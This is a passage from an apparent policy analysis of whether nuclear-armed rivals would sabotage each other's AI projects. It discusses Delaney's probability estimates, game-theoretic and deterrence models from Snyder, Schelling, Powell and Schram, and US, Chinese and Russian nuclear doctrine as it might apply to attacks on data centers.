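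Another objection from RAND is that the threat of sabotage might not stop anyone from racing. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racer would still have to spend money and time on protection, and that a racer who ignored every warning would reveal its intentions. RAND's objection is a serious one to MAIM as a way of keeping the peace. But if it is right, sabotage is more likely, because a rival whose threats do not stop the leader has to carry them out or accept defeat.

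### Delaney's three claims

Delaney reduces the MAIM argument to three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Claim | Main support | Main doubt | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates research | Nuclear deterrence might survive | About 70% |
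| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | States go to extraordinary lengths to protect their sovereignty | Fear of escalation | About 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Hawks may prevail, or the attacks may not work well enough | About 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that this process will hold back American AI. He calls the claims largely independent, but the multiplication is valid either way because each estimate assumes that the previous claims are true. The result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 39 percent if all three estimates were 10 points higher, and 15 percent if they were 10 points lower.

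Delaney uses "disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. Fearon's arguments about disarming strikes count against this claim, and Delaney agrees that an attempt to disable China's arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discussed Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with swarms of tiny drones, but reached no firm view on whether he was right.

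What China believes matters more here than who is right. Delaney expects China to spy effectively on American labs, but a spy who can report what an AI system does today may not know how it will affect the balance of power in three years. If AI improved extremely fast, China might not notice until it was too late, and if it improved slowly, the United States might never get far enough ahead to frighten China. Delaney thinks the improvement will most likely take months or years, leaving China time to see the danger. His 70 percent estimate partly reflects his expectation that Chinese leaders will become much more alert to AI than they are now.

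The claim that China would act covers attacks of very different severity. Delaney's list runs from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage through assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes to nuclear detonations. He thinks each step up in severity is much less likely than the one before. China would be unlikely to start with the most severe attacks, and milder ones would leave time to negotiate.

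China has less reason to attack American data centers if it can steal American models or copy them quickly, because it can then stay close enough behind to be safe, although it has fewer chips to run them on. Russia has no such hope of keeping up, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason to sabotage than China does. Attacks on American soil would also seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

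The hardest claim to judge is that the United States would back down. China has issued many "final warnings" without doing much afterward, so Washington might think it was bluffing. American developers might continue training in hardened underground sites or spread it over many locations. On the other hand, China might insert malicious code into American models, or merely claim to have done so, which might make American commanders hesitate to use those models in weapons. China might also offer to limit its own AI, which would let an American president describe a retreat as a deal.

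Delaney's headline figure of 25 percent understates the chance of sabotage, because it counts only cases in which the United States gives way. His estimates for the first two claims imply a 42 percent chance that China both fears disempowerment and does enough damage to delay American AI by six months. Lesser sabotage must be more likely than that, because a six-month delay would take a lot of damage. The difference between 42 and 25 percent represents cases in which China does that much damage and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would end in war, and in others American companies would repair the damage and continue.

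These estimates are one researcher's judgments about events without precedent, so they can't be relied on heavily. But anyone who believes that no one will attack needs to explain which estimate is badly wrong. Fear of war mainly affects the 60 percent estimate for Chinese action, and Delaney had already taken that fear into account.

### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

In Delaney's chain, one country attacks and the other responds. But each country could sabotage the other, and Root (2026) models that situation as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the model, each country does better by committing sabotage, whatever its rival does. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, even though both countries would be better off if neither committed it.

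The payoffs below are illustrative. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States sabotages** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging and 3 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by refraining. The United States does better by sabotaging either way, and so does China. Both therefore sabotage and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by refraining. Any other numbers ranked in the same order would give the same result.

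This version of the game leaves out war. To include it, suppose each act of sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by *L*, the chance that it starts a war multiplied by the harm of that war. Before subtracting *L*, a country gains 2 from sabotage if the other refrains and 1 if the other sabotages. If *L* is less than 1, mutual sabotage is still the equilibrium. If *L* is between 1 and 2, each country wants to sabotage only if the other does not, which is the game of chicken. If *L* is more than 2, both refrain. Fear of war therefore prevents sabotage if *L* is large enough, which depends on how likely a covert operation is to start a war.

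The assumption that the countries play only once also matters greatly. In a repeated game, each could refrain for as long as the other did and retaliate forever after a single betrayal. Leaving *L* aside, a country that kept the peace would get 3 in every round, while a country that broke it would get 5 once and 1 in each later round. A country therefore gains nothing by breaking the peace if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. For this arrangement to work, each country must also be able to tell when the other has cheated, which is difficult if sabotage looks like an ordinary breakdown.

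Ordinary rivalry between the United States and China is a repeated game, because both governments expect to deal with each other for decades. The one-shot version applies when a government thinks its rival is about to win for good, since there may be no later round in which to retaliate. Its bleak result, like the rest of the case for sabotage, therefore depends on that belief. If leaders expect AI to advance gradually, with each side sometimes ahead, they have much more reason to leave each other alone.

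### What the CNAS report recommends

Americans have begun to publicly discuss sabotaging a Chinese project. CNAS published Stokes's report on August 27, 2026, and some coverage made it sound like a call to war. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins 2026) attributed the advice in its title to Stokes, whom it called a "Former Obama Admin Official." The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was more careful.

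Stokes formally recommends an exercise on possible American intervention against a Chinese AGI project. The recommendation does not mention bombing, and it appears in a list that also calls for diplomatic channels with China. But The Star reported that Stokes wants the government to study diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, and that the military options include striking data centers before China has AGI. Wilkins quotes him as writing that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

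At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. That is somewhat more than holding an exercise but much less than advising an attack, so it was fair for headlines to use the word "consider" but not "bomb."

Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. He thinks China's alleged record of theft would justify this, but he admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not organized themselves to collect technological secrets.

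One think tank analyst does not make American policy, but he took fear of war into account and still kept sabotage as an option, partly because he thought hacking might not bring large-scale retaliation. An analyst in Beijing could reason the same way about American data centers.

The reactions to the report mostly concerned bombing. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told reporters that striking data centers over what they might do in the future would be "the height of recklessness." In China, Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of the state-run *Global Times*, threatened missile strikes on the American mainland if the United States attacked Chinese data centers militarily, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu does not speak for the government, but his threat illustrates why open attack looks so dangerous. Such a threat is easiest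 to make in response to a military attack, and would be much harder to make over a training run that had failed for unknown reasons.

### Whether Chinese leaders think they could decisively lose

American leaders have told China that second place in the AI race would be a disaster. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds such talk worrying. A Chinese official who believed Trump would have a strong motive for sabotage.

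The evidence about what Chinese leaders believe about AGI is mixed. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces official interest in AGI back several years. In 2018, Xi Jinping led a Politburo session that treated frontier AI breakthroughs as a source of national power. Beijing and other local governments began their own AGI initiatives from 2020, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, included targets linked to AGI in its plans for modernizing the country. According to the same article, the Party puts equal weight on spreading AI through the economy and believes that each aim supports the other.

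Many foreign observers once took comfort in the belief that China saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that this reading is getting harder to defend. China's aims are hard to interpret partly because the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. In 2017, a reader could safely assume that Beijing meant the latter. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to advance together, and it stresses putting them to valuable use. A government seeking either superintelligence or better factories could have written that.

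Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of limits on their industry and partly because of Beijing's own priorities. An article in American Affairs criticizes Americans for judging the contest by benchmark scores, data center size and AGI forecasts, and rarely by the measures China prefers. The article says Beijing certainly wants to lead the world in AI. But a government that expects to lead through cheap products and wide adoption may not panic when an American lab trains a more powerful model.

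CNAS finds several motives at work in China. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

There is decent evidence that Chinese leaders want AGI as a source of national power, but much less that they believe a rival who gets it first will end China's independence. For now, that makes desperate sabotage less likely than *Superintelligence Strategy* implies. But a government doesn't need to be desperate to choose sabotage that carries a very low risk of war. And a government that concluded late that it was losing the race to AGI would have little time to try less aggressive options.

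## What deterrence theory says about attacks too small for a nuclear reply

If China ruined an American AI training run, the president would gain very little by replying with nuclear weapons. The run would still be ruined, and China could destroy American cities in return. Chinese leaders know this, so they would find a threat of nuclear retaliation hard to believe. Strategists call this a credibility problem, and it affects any threat that a government would regret carrying out.

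Nuclear weapons are better at deterring large attacks than small ones. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that nuclear weapons are so destructive that even a small chance of their use tends to deter. He thinks the American arsenal may do much to discourage a large attack, since crippling the country's AI industry would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks." But he is certain that attacks below some threshold would run little or no risk of a nuclear reply. Probably nobody, including the government under attack, would know in advance exactly where that threshold lies.

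Cold War strategists argued for decades about what happens when an attack is too small for a nuclear reply. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, no other body of strategic thought rivals theirs in depth, and it should remain useful for AI if people apply it with care.

### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If two nuclear powers can each destroy the other no matter who strikes first, neither has a reason to start a nuclear war. Each may then feel safer starting a smaller fight, because it expects the other to keep it small. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the paradox as nuclear stability making lower levels of conflict less stable.

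The paradox implies that fear of a major war, which advocates of an American lead count on to deter sabotage of data centers, can also encourage it. If such a war would be unbearable for the United States, American leaders have a strong reason not to answer sabotage with an air strike that might lead to one, and a saboteur can count on their caution.

The paradox explains why a government might feel able to commit sabotage, but not why it would want to. The victim can also still use milder punishments, such as sanctions or sabotage of its own. And the paradox depends on both governments trusting that a small fight will stay small, an assumption the economist Thomas Schelling disputed.

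### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, thought a government could use the danger of nuclear war to deter smaller attacks without claiming that it would deliberately destroy itself. It could threaten to start something that might get out of hand, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance." For example, someone in a small boat can't believably threaten to drown both passengers over a minor disagreement, but can start rocking the boat and risk tipping it over.

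*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) describes several ways a limited fight could get out of control. A warning system might report a missile launch that never happened, and officers would be more likely to believe it in wartime. A unit might misread a map and attack something vital. Strikes on communications might make a government fear that it was about to lose control of its nuclear forces.

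These dangers grow the longer a fight lasts, and Schram models this. At any moment the fight may turn nuclear, at a rate *q*, or end in an ordinary victory, at a rate of α/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how quickly ordinary fights end. The chance of a nuclear ending is *q* divided by the sum of the two rates. Evenly matched sides fight for longer, so their risk is greater. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for *q*, the chance is about 4.8 percent in an even match and 1.8 percent when one side is 90 percent likely to win.

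Fear of nuclear war does not always produce restraint. A government may act quickly and overwhelmingly to finish before anything goes wrong, which is how Schram explains the Soviet repression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956. A leader who thought this way about a rival's AI project might prefer one crippling blow to years of small attacks. The model also assumes that the stakes are too low for anyone to start a nuclear war on purpose. A leader who expected superintelligence to end their state would not accept that assumption.

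The danger of sabotage depends heavily on what the target is connected to. The Modern War Institute essay considers how militaries might build AI into the systems that detect a nuclear attack and help leaders respond. False data fed to such a system could disable its safeguards, and the essay suggests that nuclear powers might come to treat such tampering as off limits. Ruining a training run at a commercial lab carries much less of this danger, and if the engineers blame the failure on a bug, no confrontation begins.

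### Small steps and red lines

Schelling's chapter "The Art of Commitment," in *Arms and Influence* (1966), describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, each step not much worse than what his parents have just allowed, and before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Strategists call this salami tactics. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut away their own party slice by slice.

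Small steps work because commitments don't cover every minor violation. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. "There is some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative," Schelling wrote, adding that the threshold itself is usually unclear. An intruder can test it with a minor trespass, call the trespass an accident if the other side objects, and go further if it doesn't. According to a RAND report, Russia, China and Iran have all used measures short of war to stretch American thresholds in eastern Europe, east Asia and the Middle East.

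Sabotage only partly suits salami tactics. An attacker can begin with damage that resembles ordinary technical trouble. But Maass finds that salami tactics are more appealing when retaliation would be damaging, when the other side is unlikely to reverse the gains, when each grab is easy, and when the aggressor can calm fears of further grabs. Sabotage of a nuclear power's AI project meets the first condition and may be easy. Its gains are easier to reverse than a seizure of land, however, because the developer can repeat a ruined training run. A saboteur who wants to stop the whole project also can't plausibly promise to leave it alone after one attack.

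Schelling warned that testing a commitment with small steps can fail. The Soviet Union increased its involvement in Cuba step by step until the United States suddenly refused to tolerate any more. The Korean War may have begun as a probe that its planners hoped Washington would ignore. A government can make vague commitments more frightening by occasionally reacting when it doesn't have to. Schelling compared this to placing an occasional booby trap at random when reliable tripwires are not available.

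Mueller accepts that explicit red lines can make a threat more believable, but he notes that they also let an opponent safely come right up to the line, when a vaguer threat might have kept it farther away. He adds that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly declined to carry out such threats over the past decade.

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, from "compellence," which aims to make an opponent act or stop something already under way. A threat to sabotage an existing AI project unless its owner halts it is therefore compellence. Such a threat needs a deadline, and the side making it often has to start inflicting the punishment and continue until the other side gives in.

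That rules out any punishment the attacker could not bear to keep inflicting, such as bombing a nuclear power. Steady pressure is more practical. Schelling described landlords who turn off the water and electricity instead of dragging tenants out, and President Truman, who made the French army leave an Italian valley in June 1945 by cutting off its supplies. Refusing to sell a rival advanced chips is a similar kind of pressure. Low-level sabotage could be too, although the victim would be more likely to regard it as an attack.

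### Resolve and the amount of force

Simple models of brinkmanship formalize the contest of nerves that Winter-Levy described. In these models, the side with more resolve wins, where resolve is the highest risk of disaster a side will accept. Suppose a state gains *V* if its rival backs down, gets nothing if it backs down itself, and loses *C* in a disaster. It will accept a risk of up to *V*/(*V* + *C*). If *C* is 1,000, a state that stands to gain 100 will accept a risk of about 9 percent, and one that stands to gain 500 will accept about 33 percent.

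Military strength plays almost no part in these models, although leaders in real crises have had to weigh the pressure that force brings against the danger it creates. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, models this tradeoff by letting a challenger use more military power at a greater risk of nuclear escalation. His main result is that the challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. If China thought the United States would run greater risks to protect its data centers than China would run to destroy them, the model implies that China would choose milder attacks.

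In Powell's version of the stability-instability paradox, smaller conflicts become more likely and very violent ones less likely when the nuclear balance is less stable, meaning that each increase in force adds more nuclear risk. One way to understand this is that a challenger who would otherwise have used a lot of force settles for a little. In the usual version, smaller conflicts become more likely because the balance is stable.

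*Threading the Needle* (2025) considers when limited conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent. One condition is that the challenger has an option that would succeed militarily without escalating the conflict further than it wants. Such an option is hard to find against data centers. Bombing might do enough damage but would probably escalate too far, while hacking might avoid escalation but do too little damage.

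### Hassling a rising rival

Limited attacks can also weaken an opponent, whether or not they frighten it. Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, calls this "hassling" and argues in *Hassling* (2021) that it can prevent a larger war. If smaller attacks slow a rival's rise, a state that is losing its lead has less reason to start a preventive war. *Hassling as Money Burning* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If the hassling might continue even after a major war, victory is worth less, so there is less reason to start the war.

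Schram's cases are Israel's 2007 operation against a Syrian reactor, American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and full-scale invasions followed the campaigns in Iraq and Ukraine. These cases are weak evidence that hassling would keep the peace between the United States and China.

In a later variant, Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, showed how skill at hassling can backfire. (The working paper is dated before the published version of the earlier article.) The model has two players, a rising state and its rival, who are dividing something worth 1 in total. They move in this order:

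1. The rising state chooses how much to invest in future strength, *t*. An AI project could be such an investment.
2. The rival sees *t* and either goes to war immediately or hassles at some level *h*, which can be zero. Hassling cancels *h* units of the investment and costs the rival *h*²/*F*. A higher *F* means that the rival is better at hassling. The rising state knows something about *F*, but not its exact value.
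3. If there is no war, the rival offers the rising state a share of the prize.
4. The rising state accepts the offer or goes to war.

Let ρ be the rising state's chance of winning an immediate war, and let war cost the rising state *a* and the rival *d*. Investment raises that chance by *t* and hassling lowers it by *h*, so it becomes ρ + *t* − *h*. The rival then offers the rising state ρ + *t* − *h* − *a*, just enough to prevent a war at the last step. The rival keeps the rest, minus the cost of hassling, and does best by setting *h* to *F*/2. It prefers hassling to an immediate war if *t* is at most *a* + *d* + *F*/4.

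The costs of war, *a* and *d*, do not appear in *F*/2, so within the range the model covers, making war more terrible does not reduce hassling. It only allows the rising state to build a larger project before the rival would choose war. This result resembles Snyder's paradox, but it relies on the assumption that hassling never causes a war through anger or accident.

The rising state wants to invest as much as it can without provoking a war, but it has to guess how good the rival is at hassling. In the example below, ρ is 0.5, *a* and *d* are both 0.1, and the rival is either a strong hassler, with 80 percent probability, or a weak one.

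| | *F* if weak | *F* if strong | Investment the rising state chooses | Chance of war | Payoff to a weak rival | Payoff to a strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0% | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Doubled skill | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.300 | 20% | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Before the rival improves at sabotage, the rising state keeps its project small enough that the rival would not go to war even if it were weak at sabotage. After the improvement, the rising state is more confident that the rival would choose sabotage over war, so it gambles on a larger project, and the rival gains nothing from its greater skill.

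Schram thinks something like this may explain Saddam Hussein's behavior before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1998, after Iraq turned away weapons inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days. Saddam may have expected another limited attack and taken risks that he would have avoided if he had thought war was the only way the United States could respond. Openly preparing to sabotage AI projects could likewise make rivals more ambitious, rather than more cautious as hoped, unless the sabotage was so easy and reliable that building the project became pointless.

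The model also assumes that the rival can see exactly how large the investment is. The Modern War Institute essay doubts that this would be true of superintelligence. British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that detected the Soviet Union's secret atomic test, but probably nothing comparable would reveal the first superintelligence, so a government might hassle a harmless project and miss the dangerous one.

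### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller starts from the defender's problem and describes three approaches, which a government can combine.

"Protect and preempt" includes active defenses, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. The defender pays for most of this in advance, and one neglected weak point may make much of it useless. Mueller adds that deterrence by denial requires attackers to expect serious losses as well as probable failure. A country can lose its army in a failed invasion but may lose very little in a failed hack, so even a small chance of success can justify trying. Preempting means attacking the other side's means of attack first, which could itself lead to a major war.

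"Threaten and respond" may be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for a military meant to deter China. But threatening only to damage China's AI in return might not be enough, because a country that is losing the race could welcome an exchange that set both sides back. Threats of larger punishment are harder to believe. Mueller mentions placing possible targets near civilians as a way to make escalation look more likely. The remote sites that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends would make it look less likely, and might make a leader more willing to order an attack.

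"Reassure and reward" is meant to make leaving the project alone more attractive. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought their situation was desperate. He thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel the same way. The United States could offer technology exchanges or more openness about its plans. Such offers tend to work best if the benefits continue only while the other side behaves well.

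These approaches can conflict, as in the dispute over whether to harden data centers. Mueller therefore favors measures that help without threatening anyone, such as resilience and better ways to identify attackers.

### Cyber conflict without a peacetime

In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that cyber conflict doesn't fit deterrence theory, which usually treats an attack as an interruption of peace. Connected networks keep rivals in constant contact, so each is always looking for weaknesses in the other's systems. Few of their operations come close to an armed attack, but the gains accumulate. Fischerkeller and Harknett thought a government that waits for an attack and then threatens punishment will always be behind, and that it should instead compete continuously by finding weaknesses first and disrupting its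 rival's operations.

United States Cyber Command adopted a version of this idea, called persistent engagement, in 2018. Fischerkeller and Harknett thought deterrence still applied to cyber operations as destructive as an armed attack.

Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, warned in 2019 that persistent engagement might calm the conflict but could also make adversaries more aggressive. Each government can regard its own intrusions as defensive and the other's as escalation, and respond with more intrusions, creating a cycle that makes the conflict worse.

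Constant competition describes spying on AI labs well, but it may not cover the destruction of a major training run, which might fall under the exception for very damaging attacks. It does change how sabotage might begin, because intruders may already be inside a rival's systems when a crisis starts. A leader could then order damage without months of preparation, and would have less time to reconsider.

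### How small risks add up

A campaign of sabotage can be dangerous even if each attack is fairly safe, and a leader who approves each attack separately might never notice the total risk. If each attack has an independent probability *w* of starting a war, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks does so is 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ. With *w* at 1 percent, the risk is about 10 percent for ten attacks, 39 percent for fifty, and 63 percent for a hundred.

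Repeated sabotage can still be worth the risk, because the chance of success adds up along with the chance of war. In the earlier illustration, each act of fairly effective covert sabotage had a 5 percent chance of stopping the rival and a 0.2 percent chance of starting a war. A saboteur who continued until one or the other happened would stop the rival about 96 percent of the time and start a war about 4 percent of the time. If sabotage can only delay the project, however, the saboteur has to keep attacking, and the risk of war keeps growing.

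The 39 percent figure holds only if the attacks are independent, and there are good reasons to think they would not be. The table compares four possibilities for a campaign of fifty attacks.

| Assumption about the victim | Risk of war from the first attack | Risk from all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack independently carries a 1 percent risk | 1% | 39% |
| The victim loses patience, and the risk rises steadily from 0.04 to 2 percent per attack | 0.04% | 40% |
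| There is a 10 percent chance that the victim is aggressive, in which case each attack carries a 10 percent risk; otherwise there is no risk | 1% | 10% |
| The victim has a fixed threshold, and there is a 1 percent chance that attacks of this size cross it | 1% | 1% |

If the victim is losing patience, the first ten attacks together carry only about a 2 percent risk of war, while the last ten carry about 17 percent, so early success would give the saboteur false confidence. If the saboteur is instead unsure whether the victim is aggressive, it has good reason to feel safer after ten attacks without a war, because the chance that the victim is aggressive falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

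When several attacks go unanswered, the saboteur can't at first tell whether the victim is tolerant or running out of patience. Even if the victim does tolerate small attacks, that is poor evidence that it would tolerate a larger one. Discovering many attacks at once could also lead the victim to treat them as connected. A victim that found fifty intrusions in one week might see them as preparation for war, even though it would have ignored any one of them.

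### What theory predicts for AI sabotage

Most of these theories broadly imply that spying and minor sabotage of AI projects should be much more common between nuclear powers than open strikes. They also imply that sabotage should usually escalate in small steps, and become more serious if a rival seems close to gaining lasting dominance through its AI project. War should remain unlikely after any single operation, but be more likely during a military crisis or a long campaign of such operations.

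An open strike on a nuclear power's data centers outside an existing war would count against this expectation, because it would suggest that nuclear weapons deter even large attacks less well than most strategists think. If nuclear powers repeatedly answered minor sabotage with military force, that would count against Snyder's paradox and support the view that fear of war can prevent sabotage altogether.

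Restraint would also be evidence for them, but it is hard to observe, because outsiders can't distinguish an attack that passes for a malfunction from no attack. The most convincing case would be a government that was falling badly behind, had access to its rival's systems, and still chose not to damage them. Outsiders might learn of such a decision only years later, from leaked or declassified records.

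If advances in AI began to threaten nuclear forces, the usual form of the stability-instability paradox and Powell's version would predict different things. The usual form predicts that a less stable nuclear balance would make governments more cautious about even minor sabotage. Powell's model predicts that governments would shift from the most violent attacks to milder ones if the instability meant that each increase in force added more nuclear risk.

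## Declared nuclear policies and data centers on allied soil

The United States, China and Russia have each published statements of when they would consider using nuclear weapons. These offer a partial check on the argument's first premise, that a nuclear power would treat a serious attack on its data centers as an act of war. The key passages don't mention data centers, so the answer depends on how broadly their more general wording is read. They also cover only the use of nuclear weapons, not the lower threshold for responding with armed force.

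### What the United States has threatened

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the first Trump administration reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" in which the vital interests of the United States, its allies or its partners were at stake. The Obama administration had used the same phrase in 2010. The 2018 review added examples of non-nuclear attacks that might qualify, including attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, an ally or a partner. An analysis published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, called the addition unprecedented.

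The examples do not mention hacking, but Air & Space Forces Magazine took them to cover a debilitating cyberattack, or one that badly damaged something like the power grid. A data center is infrastructure, but the review limits its examples to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." A ruined training run hardly fits, since it would set back one company without disrupting the rest of the country. An attack that shut down dozens of data centers, along with the banks and hospitals that rely on them, would fit much better.

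The Biden administration dropped the examples. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) states that nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks," but does not list those other attacks. The department considered a "no first use" policy, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and a "sole purpose" policy, a declaration that the weapons exist only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. It rejected both of these stricter policies because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage, and because some allies and partners were particularly vulnerable to them.

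The department also conceded that a nuclear threat against China or Russia might not be credible in some cases, and saw some opportunity to rely on other means in those cases. Sabotage of a single data center is a good example of such a case.

President Trump's second administration has not published a new posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that there would be no formal one and that the declaratory policy from Trump's first term "was very good," as Liang reported in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (2026). In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). It isn't entirely clear whether that means the 2018 or the 2022 wording. Both allow, but do not require, a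 president to answer a large enough non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

### Chinese and Russian policy

China's position is much simpler. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints a 2019 white paper in which China promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances." A November 2025 white paper repeated this promise. Under this policy, China would not respond with nuclear weapons if its data centers were hacked or even bombed. It could still respond with conventional missiles, which its Rocket Force operates alongside the nuclear ones.

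China could easily break its no-first-use pledge, and American planners don't rely on it. The 2022 review warned that China's growing arsenal might let it adopt new strategies, including limited nuclear first use. The pledge therefore probably does little to reassure an American president who is considering a strike on a Chinese data center. Still, anyone who expects such a strike to start a nuclear war is predicting either that China would break its pledge or, more plausibly, that a conventional war would escalate out of control.

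Russia's 2024 doctrine is longer and more specific. Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or to those of Belarus. The loss of a commercial data center would not do that. But the doctrine also lists other conditions that make nuclear use possible, and an attack on a data center could meet some of them almost by accident:

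- The first is reliable evidence that someone has launched ballistic missiles at Russian territory, whatever the missiles carry.
- Another is a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border, whatever their target.
- A third is any action against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. "Action" is broad enough to include hacking, so it would matter a great deal whether a data center also did work for the nuclear forces.

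Russia's nuclear doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it. Nuclear powers support Ukraine, so Russia could apply this to Ukraine's drone strikes on the data centers of Yandex, a Russian internet company.

| Attack | American wording | Chinese wording | Russian wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers ruin a training run | Very unlikely to qualify | Rules out a nuclear reply | Qualifies only if it disrupts nuclear forces |
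| A missile destroys one data center | Could qualify, but is hard to call "strategic" | Rules out a nuclear reply | Qualifies if the missile is ballistic |
| A bombing campaign cripples national infrastructure | Qualifies | Rules out a nuclear reply | Qualifies if it critically threatens the state |

An attack "qualifies" only in the sense that a government has said it might respond with nuclear weapons. Even Russia's president would be extremely reluctant to start a nuclear war over a single conventional missile strike on a data center.

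### Why governments stay vague

In both American reviews, the United States aims to keep an adversary unsure, and uncertainty about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response is a formal principle of the Russian doctrine. Britain and France are even more open about their ambiguity. The British government says it is "deliberately ambiguous" about when it would use nuclear weapons because this complicates an aggressor's calculations. In a 2025 review, the French government argued that refusing to define its vital interests discourages attempts to get around its deterrent.

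In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron offered European partners a closer link to French nuclear forces but no strict guarantee, which he said would lower the nuclear threshold. If a president published a list of protected sites and someone hit one of them, the president would have to use force or admit to bluffing.

A vague nuclear threat deters a bombing campaign better than it deters sabotage, because sabotage is usually too small to make a nuclear reply credible. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the United States has left open the option of a nuclear reply to a cyberattack, but that threat does little to protect an AI company from having its files corrupted.

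### How a cyberattack could trigger Article 5

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America is an attack on all. Their leaders have since clarified that a significant cyberattack may count as an armed attack, according to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025). In a statement at the 2021 Brussels summit, quoted in Digital Watch's *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*, they also recognized that many malicious cyber operations might together amount to an armed attack even if no single one did. In principle, this is a sensible response to an adversary that keeps each attack small to avoid triggering Article 5.

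The North Atlantic Council, in which every member has a seat, decides case by case and by consensus. Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, doubts that members could always attribute a cyberattack with enough certainty to justify a response. The attacked country must also request or consent to collective action, so a government that preferred to keep a breach quiet could choose not to ask.

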